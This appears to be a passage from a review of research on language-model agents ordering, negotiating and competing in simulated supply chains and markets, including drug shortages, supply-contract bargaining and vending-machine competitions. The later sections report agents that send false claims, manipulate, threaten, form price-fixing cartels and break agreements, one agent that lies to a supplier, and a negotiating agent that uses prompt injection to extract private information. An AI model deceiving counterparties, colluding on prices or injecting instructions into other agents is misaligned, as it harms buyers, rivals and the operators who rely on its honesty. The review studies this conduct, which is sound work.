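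The two studies also measure different things. Low variance within a run means a firm's orders stay fairly level from week to week. But a firm could order a steady 8 cases in one run and a steady 14 in the next, and a supplier that had planned for 8 would run short. The mixed-ability study can't separate this variation between runs from the effect of customers, because it drew demand at random. Its figures are consistent with unreliable agents, since the standard deviation of order variance was larger than the mean for the weaker agents.

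### Drug shortages and public warnings

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates drug shortages with language-model agents. The agents play several manufacturers of one drug, a consortium that buys for healthcare providers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can warn the public about shortages. Patients need the same amount of the drug in every period, and at the start the manufacturers can make exactly that much. A disruption may then cut a manufacturer's capacity by a fixed share for some time.

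Each period follows a set order:

1. Manufacturers with a disruption learn how much capacity they have left and when they will recover.
2. The FDA agent sees the disruptions and the last period's totals, and decides whether to issue an announcement.
3. The other manufacturers decide whether to pay for more capacity, which becomes available one period later.
4. At the same time, the buyer decides how much to order, including any stockpile.
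5. The simulation divides the order equally among the manufacturers and passes whatever one cannot make to the others, up to their capacity.

The agents have different information. A manufacturer sees only its own capacity and orders, so it can't tell whether a rise in orders comes from a rival's disruption or from stockpiling. The buyer has no information about how long a disruption will last. The FDA agent sees total orders and total supply but not the buyer's stock. Each agent writes an analysis of its situation before making a decision based on it, so researchers can see how the agent interpreted an announcement.

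Suppose four manufacturers can each make 25 units and patients need 100. One loses 40 per cent of its capacity and makes 15, so supply falls to 90. If the buyer orders 100, the simulation records a shortage of 10. If the buyer orders 120 as a precaution, the recorded shortage is 30, because the simulation measures shortage against orders rather than patients' needs. The FDA agent then sees a shortage three times as large and may issue a more urgent warning. If the three healthy manufacturers each respond by adding 10 units of capacity, they add 30 units to fill a real gap of 10.

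Even a single buyer with no rivals can therefore send a false signal by stockpiling. Manufacturers and the buyer read the same warning, so it has to encourage investment without encouraging hoarding. Cui and colleagues report that alerts help to resolve shortages, but that a proactive policy of warning early leads to more stockpiling and resolves shortages less well than a reactive policy. The instructions influence this result because they make patient safety the buyer agent's top priority and tell it to weigh the risk of running out. The agent therefore starts with a motive to stockpile, and the model mainly determines how strongly it responds.

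To check the simulation against reality, Cui and colleagues collected 2,925 FDA shortage reports and reconstructed 51 historical shortages that had ended. Their main result is that, for shortages caused by production disruptions, the simulation had up to 84 per cent less "resolution lag" than a simpler use of the same language models. This means that the simulation followed history more closely, not that warnings made shortages 84 per cent shorter.

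The closer fit held for models from four providers, which is encouraging. But 84 per cent is the best case, 51 shortages are a small sample, and the models may have read about some of these shortages during training. A simulation can also get the length of a shortage right while getting the agents' behaviour wrong, for example if they both hoard and invest too much. Comparing the simulated orders with hospitals' actual orders would test whether the agents buy realistically.

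### No rival buyers

None of these experiments has several buyers competing for a supplier that can't fill all their orders. In the beer game, each firm has a single customer, nobody negotiates a price, and the factory's supply is unlimited. ShortageSim simulates scarcity, but its hospitals buy as one consortium, so the manufacturers never need a rule for dividing supply among buyers. A lone buyer can order too much out of caution or confusion, but it has no rivals to take a larger share from, so the incentive behind the rationing game is missing from all of these experiments.

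The simulated market in *Market-Bench* comes closer because its buyers do compete. But they compete on price, and a bidder does not get a larger share just by asking for more units than it needs.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether agents inflate their orders strategically or by mistake. Three agents would play the rationing game under proportional allocation, each needing 50 units from a supplier that has 120, and they could cancel surplus orders for free. Repeated runs would show how far their orders rise above 50 and how much they vary by chance. Researchers could then switch to uniform allocation, which removes the incentive to inflate. If orders fell back to 50, the inflation would have been strategic, and a better allocation rule could stop it. If the agents still ordered too much, the cause would more likely be the kind of error seen in the beer game, and changing the rule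 would not be enough.

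## Experiments with language-model agents that negotiate

Unlike the ordering agents, which only had to choose a quantity, agents that negotiate must also agree on a price. A shortage changes that price even if the goods cost no more to make. Researchers have run roughly 200,000 negotiations between language models, but in nearly all of them one buyer bargains with one seller, and no other buyers compete for the goods. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the agents bargain than of what they would do when several buyers need the same stock.

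### How scarcity moves a price

Suppose a buyer values a part at 100 and the part costs the seller 60. If neither has anyone else to deal with, these are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off, and an even split of the gain gives a price of 80. Now suppose a rival buyer offers the seller 95. This outside option leaves only 5 to divide, so an even split gives a price of 97.5. The price has risen by 17.5 although the part's cost and its value to the first buyer have not changed.

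Even splits are only a convention. In another common model of bargaining, an outside option matters only if it is better than the deal on offer, and the price would be 95. Under both models, most of the increase comes from the rival's bid.

Suppose the buyer agent's mandate says that a stopped production line would cost the company 1,000. If the agent treats that figure as the value of the part, the even split between 95 and 1,000 is 547.5. The figure may be accurate, since paying 900 would be better than stopping the line, but the most the company should pay also depends on its outside option. If a broker sells the same part for 130, the reservation price is 130 and the even split is 112.5, even though a stoppage would cost 1,000. The broker's price is therefore the more useful number to give the agent, as long as the broker still has stock.

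Revealing either number can weaken an agent's bargaining position. A seller that learns about the 1,000 can hold out for far more than 97.5, while a buyer that learns there is no rival can push the price back towards 80. Sellers also have a reason to invent rivals. A language-model agent may be especially likely to leak such numbers, because its mandate is in the same text it uses to compose its messages.

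### Nine models bargain over a supply contract

The experiment closest to procurement is in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Liang and Xu of the University of Connecticut. The seller's cost is $30 a unit, and the buyer resells at $60. The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

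Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main results come from 2,160 of these, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, an equilibrium in which both sides draw the correct conclusions from each other's offers.

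Liang and Xu penalised delay by giving each agent a discount factor that reduced the value of a deal with every additional round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in round one, and with a factor of 0.4 it is worth 16 per cent. After discounting, the agents captured 66.2 per cent of the possible gain, against 96.4 per cent in the benchmark. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test because a real round takes seconds. In a shortage, the extra rounds would matter if a faster rival could take the stock first, or if a person had to approve each offer.

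The more serious failure was agreeing to contracts that lost money for one side, although the agents' instructions told them to reject such contracts. This happened in 19.2 per cent of negotiations with the weakest tier of models, 0.6 per cent with the middle tier and none with the strongest. Most of the cases in the weakest tier came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. The rate was 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. It was only 2.9 per cent for the tier's third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason in this way.

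In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. A buyer can easily make this mistake by assuming it will sell every unit it orders. If it expects demand of about 40 and orders 40 units, it might count on revenue of 40 × $60 = $2,400. With the demand figures in the experiment, it would sell only about 36 units on average and earn about $2,160, because it has units left over when demand is low and can't sell extra when demand is high. If it paid $2,300, it would calculate a profit of $100 but have an expected loss of about $140. An automatic profit check before signing would catch this.

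Buyers with low demand made such mistakes in 6.3 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for buyers with high demand. Liang and Xu attribute the difference to the low-demand buyers' thinner margins. In a shortage, when a rival's bid narrows the range of acceptable prices from 60–100 to 95–100, a small arithmetic error is more likely to turn a profit into a loss.

### Impatient buyers pay more

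A buyer whose factory is about to stop can't wait, and varying the discount factors is a rough way to test how that affects the price. Buyers received 70.9 per cent of the joint gain when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4. When the factors were reversed, making the buyer the impatient side, buyers received 40.2 per cent. For a high-demand buyer ordering 80 units, this corresponds to a price increase from about $38 to about $46 a unit.

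In the benchmark, the price would rise much further, from about $32 to about $53. All nine models stayed closer to an even split than the theory predicts. If agents respond just as weakly to scarcity, prices would rise less than bargaining theory suggests, although Liang and Xu didn't test that.

The four factors in their calculation together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in how agents divided the gain. They report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of that explained variation, but a company still could not predict the result of a single negotiation from its agent's patience.

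A company can also choose its agent's level of patience when it writes the mandate. The agent's discount factor doesn't have to match what delay costs the company, so a buyer in a hurry could tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. Liang and Xu tested several settings against a patient counterpart. When delay was moderately costly, with a true discount factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if their instructions overstated their patience, but only three did so as buyers. As buyers, four did best with the true value and two with a lower one, possibly because they closed sooner. A desperate buyer therefore can't rely on getting a better deal by having its agent act patient.

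The test also made the pretence unusually easy, because it gave both agents the stated discount factors as facts. A real seller would have to guess how urgent the purchase was from the buyer's messages, its order history or news of the shortage. Liang and Xu note that hidden urgency remains untested.

### The provider of the model

Liang and Xu also paired the strongest models from the three providers with one another and with themselves. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the joint gain in each pairing. The value for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 is derived from other published figures.

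| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 54 | 59 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43 | 54 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66 | 79 | 91 |

Qwen3-Max received the largest share as a buyer against every seller, but gave away the most as a seller to every buyer. Both tendencies contributed to the 91 per cent it received as a buyer when it negotiated with itself. Liang and Xu rate Gemini-3-Pro strongest in mixed pairings, where it averaged 67 per cent as a buyer and Qwen3-Max averaged about 60. But Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen, the seller that gave away the most, and Qwen's doesn't. A company choosing a model should therefore test it in the role it will play.

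The differences between providers mostly remained when the researchers removed the chat and let the agents exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the whole explanation. Differences in training may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as providers update their models.

### Larger budgets and higher prices

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the buyer's budget in negotiations between language-model agents over electronic devices, vehicles and property. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The buyer was given the retail price and its budget, and the seller was given the retail price and the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The budget ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the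 wholesale cost, where no acceptable deal existed.

Qwen2.5-7B broke its budget most often, in 11.8 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3 per cent, and even the much stronger o3 did in 2.7 per cent. GPT-4o-mini did so least often, in 0.4 per cent, although it was the worst at avoiding losses in Liang and Xu's experiment. The budget task is much easier, because the agent compares a price with a stated limit instead of estimating revenue from uncertain demand. A company may therefore get more reliable behaviour by working out the limit itself and giving the agent a single number.

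Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. A shortage creates the same situation if the market price rises above a budget set before the shortage.

Raising the limit caused a different problem. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget as soon as the seller asked, although they were instructed to do so only if necessary. The seller then used that number as its starting point, and the buyer sometimes agreed to pay more than the retail price. In Anthropic's employee market, a buyer agent looking for a bicycle similarly announced to everyone that it had up to $100, its whole budget.

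Buyers with large budgets also bargained less. Their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't close a deal without a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also observed that agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit rather than push for a lower one. A company that raises its agent's limit during a shortage could therefore pay more even to suppliers that still have plenty of stock.

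Some agents had the opposite fault and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they reached the 30-round limit. This was most common among weaker buyers with small budgets. When goods are plentiful, such a deadlock wastes little more than computing time, but in a shortage the seller may sell the part to someone else in the meantime.

### Does the more capable agent win?

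Zhu and colleagues conclude that trading between unequal agents is an imbalanced game. Their baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest negotiators, played both sides. The average payment rose by 1 to 2 per cent when one of three weaker models replaced it as the buyer, and fell by 7 to 14 per cent when a weaker model replaced it as the seller. The comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates the result.

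Anthropic's Project Deal experiment supports the same conclusion with real goods and a better comparison. In two of its four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one of these markets and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

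Random assignment makes it unlikely that people with Opus had better things to sell. The price comparisons are less reliable because the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates might be too high if Opus found better opportunities. The experiment also compared only two models from one company.

Liang and Xu dispute the general claim that the more capable model wins. Like the other studies, theirs found that the stronger model did better within OpenAI's family. GPT-5.2 got a larger share than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, partly because it held out longer. But they argue that across providers, a model's bargaining profile can outweigh its capability, because the highly capable Qwen3-Max did so poorly as a seller.

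That argument goes further than their evidence. The mixed-provider test used only each provider's strongest model, and these models captured similarly high shares of the possible gain when bargaining with themselves. The test shows that models of roughly equal capability can divide the gain very differently. Showing that a weaker model can beat a stronger one from another provider would require pairing, say, a mid-tier Gemini with GPT-5.2. Zhu and colleagues did mix models of different strength and origin, and found that the more capable ones generally did better. The findings are compatible if capability usually helps but is a poor predictor of who wins between similarly capable models.

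Which model does best also depends on the measure. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the highest total profits as sellers. General capability may not be the best preparation for bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, compared language models with 216 people and with custom-built statistical agents in bargaining games with several players. It reports that the statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

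In a shortage, the difference between the buyer and seller roles may matter more than which side wins overall. In Liang and Xu's experiment, upgrading the seller from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 moved 7 to 14 percentage points of the joint gain to the seller, while the same upgrade for the buyer moved 3 to 10 points to the buyer. Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model. The seller had private information in their experiment, but the buyer had it in Liang and Xu's, so private information probably doesn't explain the pattern. If the pattern holds in real markets, a buyer could not fully offset a supplier's better agent by upgrading its own.

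### Friendly agents and the cost of failure

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The 2025 version counts 180,098 negotiations, while Liang and Xu cite a total of 182,812 from the 2026 version, which MIT Sloan (2026) announced in June. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results compare the instructions rather than the models. In the final round, each of the 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles over a used chair, a rental contract and a job.

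Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and advocating for one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

How firm or friendly an agent should be depends on how much its side loses when a negotiation fails, and a shortage changes that loss. Suppose a firm seller agent closes 70 per cent of its deals at a price of 90, and a friendlier one closes 95 per cent at 84. If an unsold part is worth only its cost of 60, the friendlier agent does better, averaging 82.8 per part against 81. If another buyer is waiting to pay 80, the firm agent does better, averaging 87 against 83.8. A buyer with nowhere else to go loses more from a failed negotiation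 in a shortage, so a friendly manner becomes more useful to it.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not test how agents' behaviour changes with their outside options. In the chair negotiation, they told each agent about an outside option, such as buying the same chair from a used furniture shop at a stated price, but they didn't vary it. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, their co-author Jared Curhan suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if treated coldly. This is a reasonable prediction for a supplier's agent in a shortage, but it is his judgement, not a result of the competition.

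Competition may make agents firmer. People who entered both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant instructions after they saw their first results, even though warmth was more successful overall. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, inserting instructions into its messages to make the other agent disclose private information. A buyer would have a lot to lose from this if its agent's mandate included the cost of a stopped production line.

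Anthropic found that instructions had less effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because their owners had asked for higher prices. After accounting for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. With only 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect that a competition with 180,000 negotiations would detect.

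### Accepting the first offer

When several suppliers reply to a request, an agent also has to decide how long to compare them. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this and other choices. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive proposals and pay, while other agents answer for the businesses. The data are synthetic and cover Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

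The best models came close to the optimal outcome for customers only under ideal search conditions, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

When goods are plentiful, this bias is a mistake. If one supplier offers a chip at 97 after a second and another offers it at 85 ten seconds later, an agent that takes the first offer overpays by 12. In a shortage, taking the first acceptable offer may be sensible because a second might never come. The experiment can't show whether agents would distinguish between these two situations.

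The same bias would be more worrying in a seller agent. An agent that accepted the first adequate order would allocate scarce stock first come, first served, even if its company had chosen another rule. Bansal and colleagues measured the bias in customers' agents, so seller agents may not have it. A supplier could check by sending its agent the same orders in different sequences.

### Scarcity and outside options

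None of these experiments systematically varied how much stock was available for a given number of buyers, or how good each side's outside option was.

| Study | Main conditions the researchers varied | Alternatives if talks failed |
|---|---|---|
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Model, demand, patience, use of chat | None, so both got nothing |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model, buyer's budget | None, so no sale |
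| Vaccaro and colleagues | Instructions, type of negotiation | Fixed for each role |
| Anthropic | Model | Other people in the market |
| Bansal and colleagues | Model, search, manipulation | Other businesses |

The experiments therefore can't show how much a rival's bid would raise the price, as it did from 80 to 97.5 in the opening example. The results on patience and budgets are the most relevant to a shortage, because a buyer in one often has less time and is allowed to spend more. Either change could raise the price it pays. Nobody has tested them together, and their combined effect might be smaller than the sum of their separate effects if an agent under time pressure already accepts the first price within its limit.

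Even the sales of the lab-grown ruby in Project Deal, which several buyers wanted, don't isolate the effect of competition. Opus, as the seller, asked for $60, and the bids raised the price to $65. In another run, Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer bargained it down to $35. Of the $30 difference between the final prices, $20 came from the asking prices. The other $10 arose in the bargaining, and two sales aren't enough to determine how much of it the rival bids caused.

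## Simulated markets: false claims, threats and price fixing

Most of the bargaining experiments ended when two agents reached an agreement or gave up. Real companies deal with one another for years, and a shortage gives them reasons to misstate their stock, put pressure on each other or fix prices. The best evidence on whether agents would do the same comes from simulated markets in which language-model agents run rival businesses.

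### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Agents, usually four of them, each run a vending machine at the same location and compete for the same customers. Each starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and the simulation shuts down any business that misses the fee ten days in a row. Over a simulated year, the agents buy stock from outside suppliers, set their own prices and try to make as much profit as possible. They can see one another's prices and stock, send each other money or goods, and exchange private emails.

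*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs with 13 models. One of the researchers works at Andon Labs. The study counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, a threat, manipulation, or an open or tacit proposal to coordinate sales to customers. Raising or matching a price on an agent's own initiative did not count.

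By this definition, 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned, and every run had some. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims and about 21 per cent involved collusion. Manipulation and threats made up the rest.

Li and colleagues also didn't count agents that pooled their orders to reach a supplier's minimum, because a few vending machines are negligible customers for a large supplier. That reasoning wouldn't apply to large chip buyers in a shortage, who could take most of the supply by pooling their orders.

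### Checking emails against the simulator's records

Each email went through three stages:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the email with the models' names hidden and put it in a category from a written codebook.
2. The same model listed the email's factual claims about the sender's identity, prices, cash, stock and past actions. Ordinary code then compared the claims with the simulator's records. A materially false claim made the email misaligned, whatever category it had received before.
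3. The model read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it wrote the email, but not the email itself, and looked for an intention to deceive, manipulate or collude.

For example, if an agent wrote that it had paid a rival $40 the day before, the code would check the log for the payment. A model can still fail to identify a checkable claim in an email, so the method probably misses some false claims.

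Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with two other models as judges. The share of misaligned emails was 11.5 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.4 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the overall rate is fairly stable. The judges agreed less about individual emails. All three flagged only 192 of the 428 emails that at least one judge flagged.

The comparison with human judgement is weaker. One author labelled 50 emails, and the published error rates imply that the main judge flagged four of the seven that the author considered misaligned. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it had the highest misalignment rate of any model when it played the game, at 38.1 per cent.

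### Mistakes or lies?

A false claim isn't necessarily a lie. Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries between agents. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments with their banking tool, and in 73 per cent of these cases the agent had looked at its account within the previous simulated day. The third stage had reasoning summaries for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none of the summaries confirmed an intention to deceive. But the summaries leave out much of the reasoning, and 69 emails that had looked harmless came with reasoning that showed knowing misrepresentation.

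For a factory waiting for parts, an honest mistake about a delivery can do as much damage as a lie. Li and colleagues also traced 525 promises or offers to send money or goods, and found that agents carried out only about a third of them. Some of the rest may have lapsed because the other agent didn't accept. Agents often did what they promised in misaligned emails, carrying out 57 per cent of those promises, compared with 32 per cent of those in neutral emails.

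### Does low stock make agents behave worse?

The result closest to a shortage comes from agents running low on goods. Li and colleagues compared emails sent when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run with emails sent at other times. The table gives the odds ratio for a misaligned email, where 1 means no association with low stock.

| Which emails count as misaligned | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
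|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the main judge | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| Flagged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94–1.97 |
| Flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90–1.92 |
| Flagged by all three | 1.10 | 0.71–1.70 |

Starting from the average rate of 12.6 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of misaligned emails to about 18.5 per cent, and a ratio of 1.10 to only about 13.7 per cent. The intervals for both replacement judges and for the emails that all three judges flagged include 1, so these results are compatible with no effect.

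The association held up when the researchers compared each agent with itself at other times, and when they counted only emails that at least two judges had flagged. But low stock had almost no association with false claims (odds ratio 1.07) or with collusion and threats (0.86). The increase came from manipulation, which had an odds ratio of 8.61 with a very wide interval of 2.60 to 39.15. Manipulation is also the category that depends most on interpretation, because the simulator has no record that could show whether an email was manipulative. The evidence that scarcity makes agents behave worse is therefore suggestive at best.

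The comparison also covers only the sender's own stock. In the codebook's example of manipulation, an agent with plenty of stock offers a rival with an empty machine 20 Cokes at $3 each, three times their cost, and calls this the only way to restock in time. In a shortage, a supplier's agent would be in the sender's position, but Li and colleagues did not test whether agents are more likely to make such offers to recipients with low stock.

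### Could bad behaviour escalate?

There is stronger evidence that agents respond to misaligned emails with misaligned emails of their own. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high (interval 1.25 to 2.18) when at least one of the counterparty's last five emails was misaligned. When Li and colleagues compared agents only with themselves, the odds ratio was 1.42, and the interval still excluded 1.

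Low stock and replies in kind could form a loop, although this is an inference and nobody has observed the whole loop. Suppose a seller agent wrongly tells a buyer agent that its chips have shipped. The buyer doesn't reorder and runs low, which may make its next email more likely to be misaligned. The seller may then send a misaligned reply, and any further false claim about a delivery could leave another company short.

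A rough calculation suggests that the loop would tend to fade. If the association is causal and the two agents write in turn, one misaligned email affects about five replies. It raises the chance that each is misaligned from 12.6 to about 19 per cent, which adds about 0.33 misaligned emails. An agent's own earlier misalignment had a similar association with its later emails, which doubles the figure to about 0.66. The loop would escalate only if each misaligned email led to more than one other. Starting instead from the low-stock rate of 18.5 per cent gives about 0.9, so a shortage could bring the agents close to escalation.

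Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the effect compounds. The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10 per cent with every 30 simulated days, which counts against steady escalation in this market.

### Price fixing with and without messages

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a word, if each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can end up doing this, a result that *Institutional AI* (2026) places in a line of research going back to the 1990s. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. After charging price *p* in situation *s*, the program updates its estimate:

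*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

Here *π* is the profit the program just made, *s*′ is the new situation and max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′) is the highest estimate for any price in that situation. *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. Since the situation includes the rival's last price, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to less profitable situations later.

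In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found the same outcome with language-model agents. Prices stayed above the competitive level, though how far above depended on the wording of the instructions. *Institutional AI* also describes language-model firms that divided markets among themselves without communicating. In a shortage, that could leave each buyer with only one possible supplier.

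Agents that can exchange messages may collude more openly. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, although the instructions did not suggest it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations.

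However, models differ a lot. In an interview for Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that Claude models "love to do price cartels", while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its round by charging less. Li and colleagues found smaller differences between providers in the overall rate of misaligned emails, which includes much more than cartels. How well a model could run a business by itself did not predict its rate of misaligned emails.

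Agreements can also break down quickly. Reece (2026) summarised a TechCrunch account of a newer run in which agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, so Sol didn't win despite undercutting the others.

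### Collusion among different agents

Earlier experiments mostly used identical sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ. The agents set prices repeatedly without sending messages, and most ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost the seller $1, the competitive price for two sellers was about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

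| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one maximising immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one seeing its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One language-model agent, one Q-learning program | $1.51–1.58 | 2–8% |

Unequal ability often shifted the price in one-to-one bargaining, but it hardly weakened collusion here, because the smaller model came to follow the larger one's price. Pairing different kinds of program weakened collusion more, and those pairs never settled on a common price. Keppo and colleagues connect this with a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing programs raised margins only where all local competitors used them.

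Collusion was weaker among agents that differed, but it didn't disappear. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced this to 36 per cent, and unequal data reduced it to 42 per cent.

Having more sellers also seems to protect buyers less than the paper suggests. It reports prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five, but it measures all of them against the competitive price for two sellers. In the paper's model, the competitive price is 1 + 0.25/(1 − each seller's market share), or about $1.37, $1.33 and $1.31 for three, four and five sellers. Measured against these, prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above the competitive level. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the lowest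 price among them was well above that level.

### Scarce stock and the incentive to undercut

Keppo and colleagues also give the standard condition for collusion to last. If *D* is a seller's profit in the period when it undercuts, *C* its profit while both keep to the high price, and *N* its profit once both compete, then each seller's discount factor must be at least

(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

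A shortage changes *D* because an undercutting seller can't sell goods it doesn't have. Suppose two sellers offer the same chip, which costs them $20, and buyers want 140 − *p* chips a week at a price of *p* dollars. The sellers' combined profit is highest at a price of $80, when each sells 30 chips and earns $1,800.

| Chips each seller has per week | Competitive price | Gain from undercutting once | Discount factor needed |
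|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $20 | $1,800 | 0.50 |
| 40 | $60 | $600 | 0.75 |
| 35 | $70 | $300 | 0.86 |
| 30 | $80 | $0 | – |

With 120 chips, a seller that goes just below $80 takes the whole market and doubles its profit. With 40, it gains only $600, but it also loses much less in the price war that follows, because each seller would still earn $1,600 a week, compared with nothing when chips are plentiful. In this example, a mild shortage therefore makes collusion harder to sustain. Once each seller has only 30 chips, undercutting gains nothing, because both sell out at $80 without any agreement.

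This is theory, and no published experiment seems to have tested how scarce stock affects collusion between language-model agents. But Sol's price cut shows why the amount of stock matters. Sol had told the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days at the agreed price. If that was true, cutting its price to $2.14 only sold its stock slightly faster and lost it one cent a bottle.

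### Collusion or scarcity pricing?

A price of $80 could mean that two sellers with 120 chips each are colluding, or that two sellers with 30 chips each are competing. Unsold stock is the most useful evidence for telling which, because the colluding sellers would each hold back 90 chips a week, while the competing sellers would have none left.

Keppo and colleagues use two signs of collusion: prices that settle close together and prices above the competitive level. Neither works well in a shortage without adjustment. Competing sellers also arrive at similar prices, and $80 looks like four times the competitive price if the benchmark assumes plentiful supply. A regulator or buyer would have to recalculate the benchmark from sellers' current stock. They could also watch prices as supply recovers. If each seller's stock rises from 30 to 40 chips, the price should fall to $60 under competition,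 but collusion could keep it at $80.

Both checks depend on honest information about stock, and sellers have a reason to hide it. Also, if buyers' orders overstate demand by 40 chips at every price, two sellers with 40 chips each would calculate a market-clearing price of $100 instead of $60, even if neither was colluding. Emails that propose a price floor are much clearer evidence of collusion, but agents that only watch each other's prices don't send such emails.

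### Rivals without rules of conduct

The vending agents were competing retailers, while a buyer and its supplier both gain from making a deal. The price-fixing results are therefore more relevant to several seller agents serving the same market than to one buyer agent and one seller agent. Andon Labs also describes behaviour closer to procurement. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

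The simulation doesn't reproduce a general shortage either. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that the newer single-agent version includes delayed or failed deliveries, but in the Arena the suppliers serve thousands of other customers. Although an agent can run out of drinks, a few vending machines buy too little to exhaust a supplier's stock.

The agents had instructions to run their businesses profitably but no rules about deception or collusion. Companies would presumably add such rules, which can strongly affect how language-model agents behave. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. Few sellers would want that result, because the price was close to cost and well below the competitive level.

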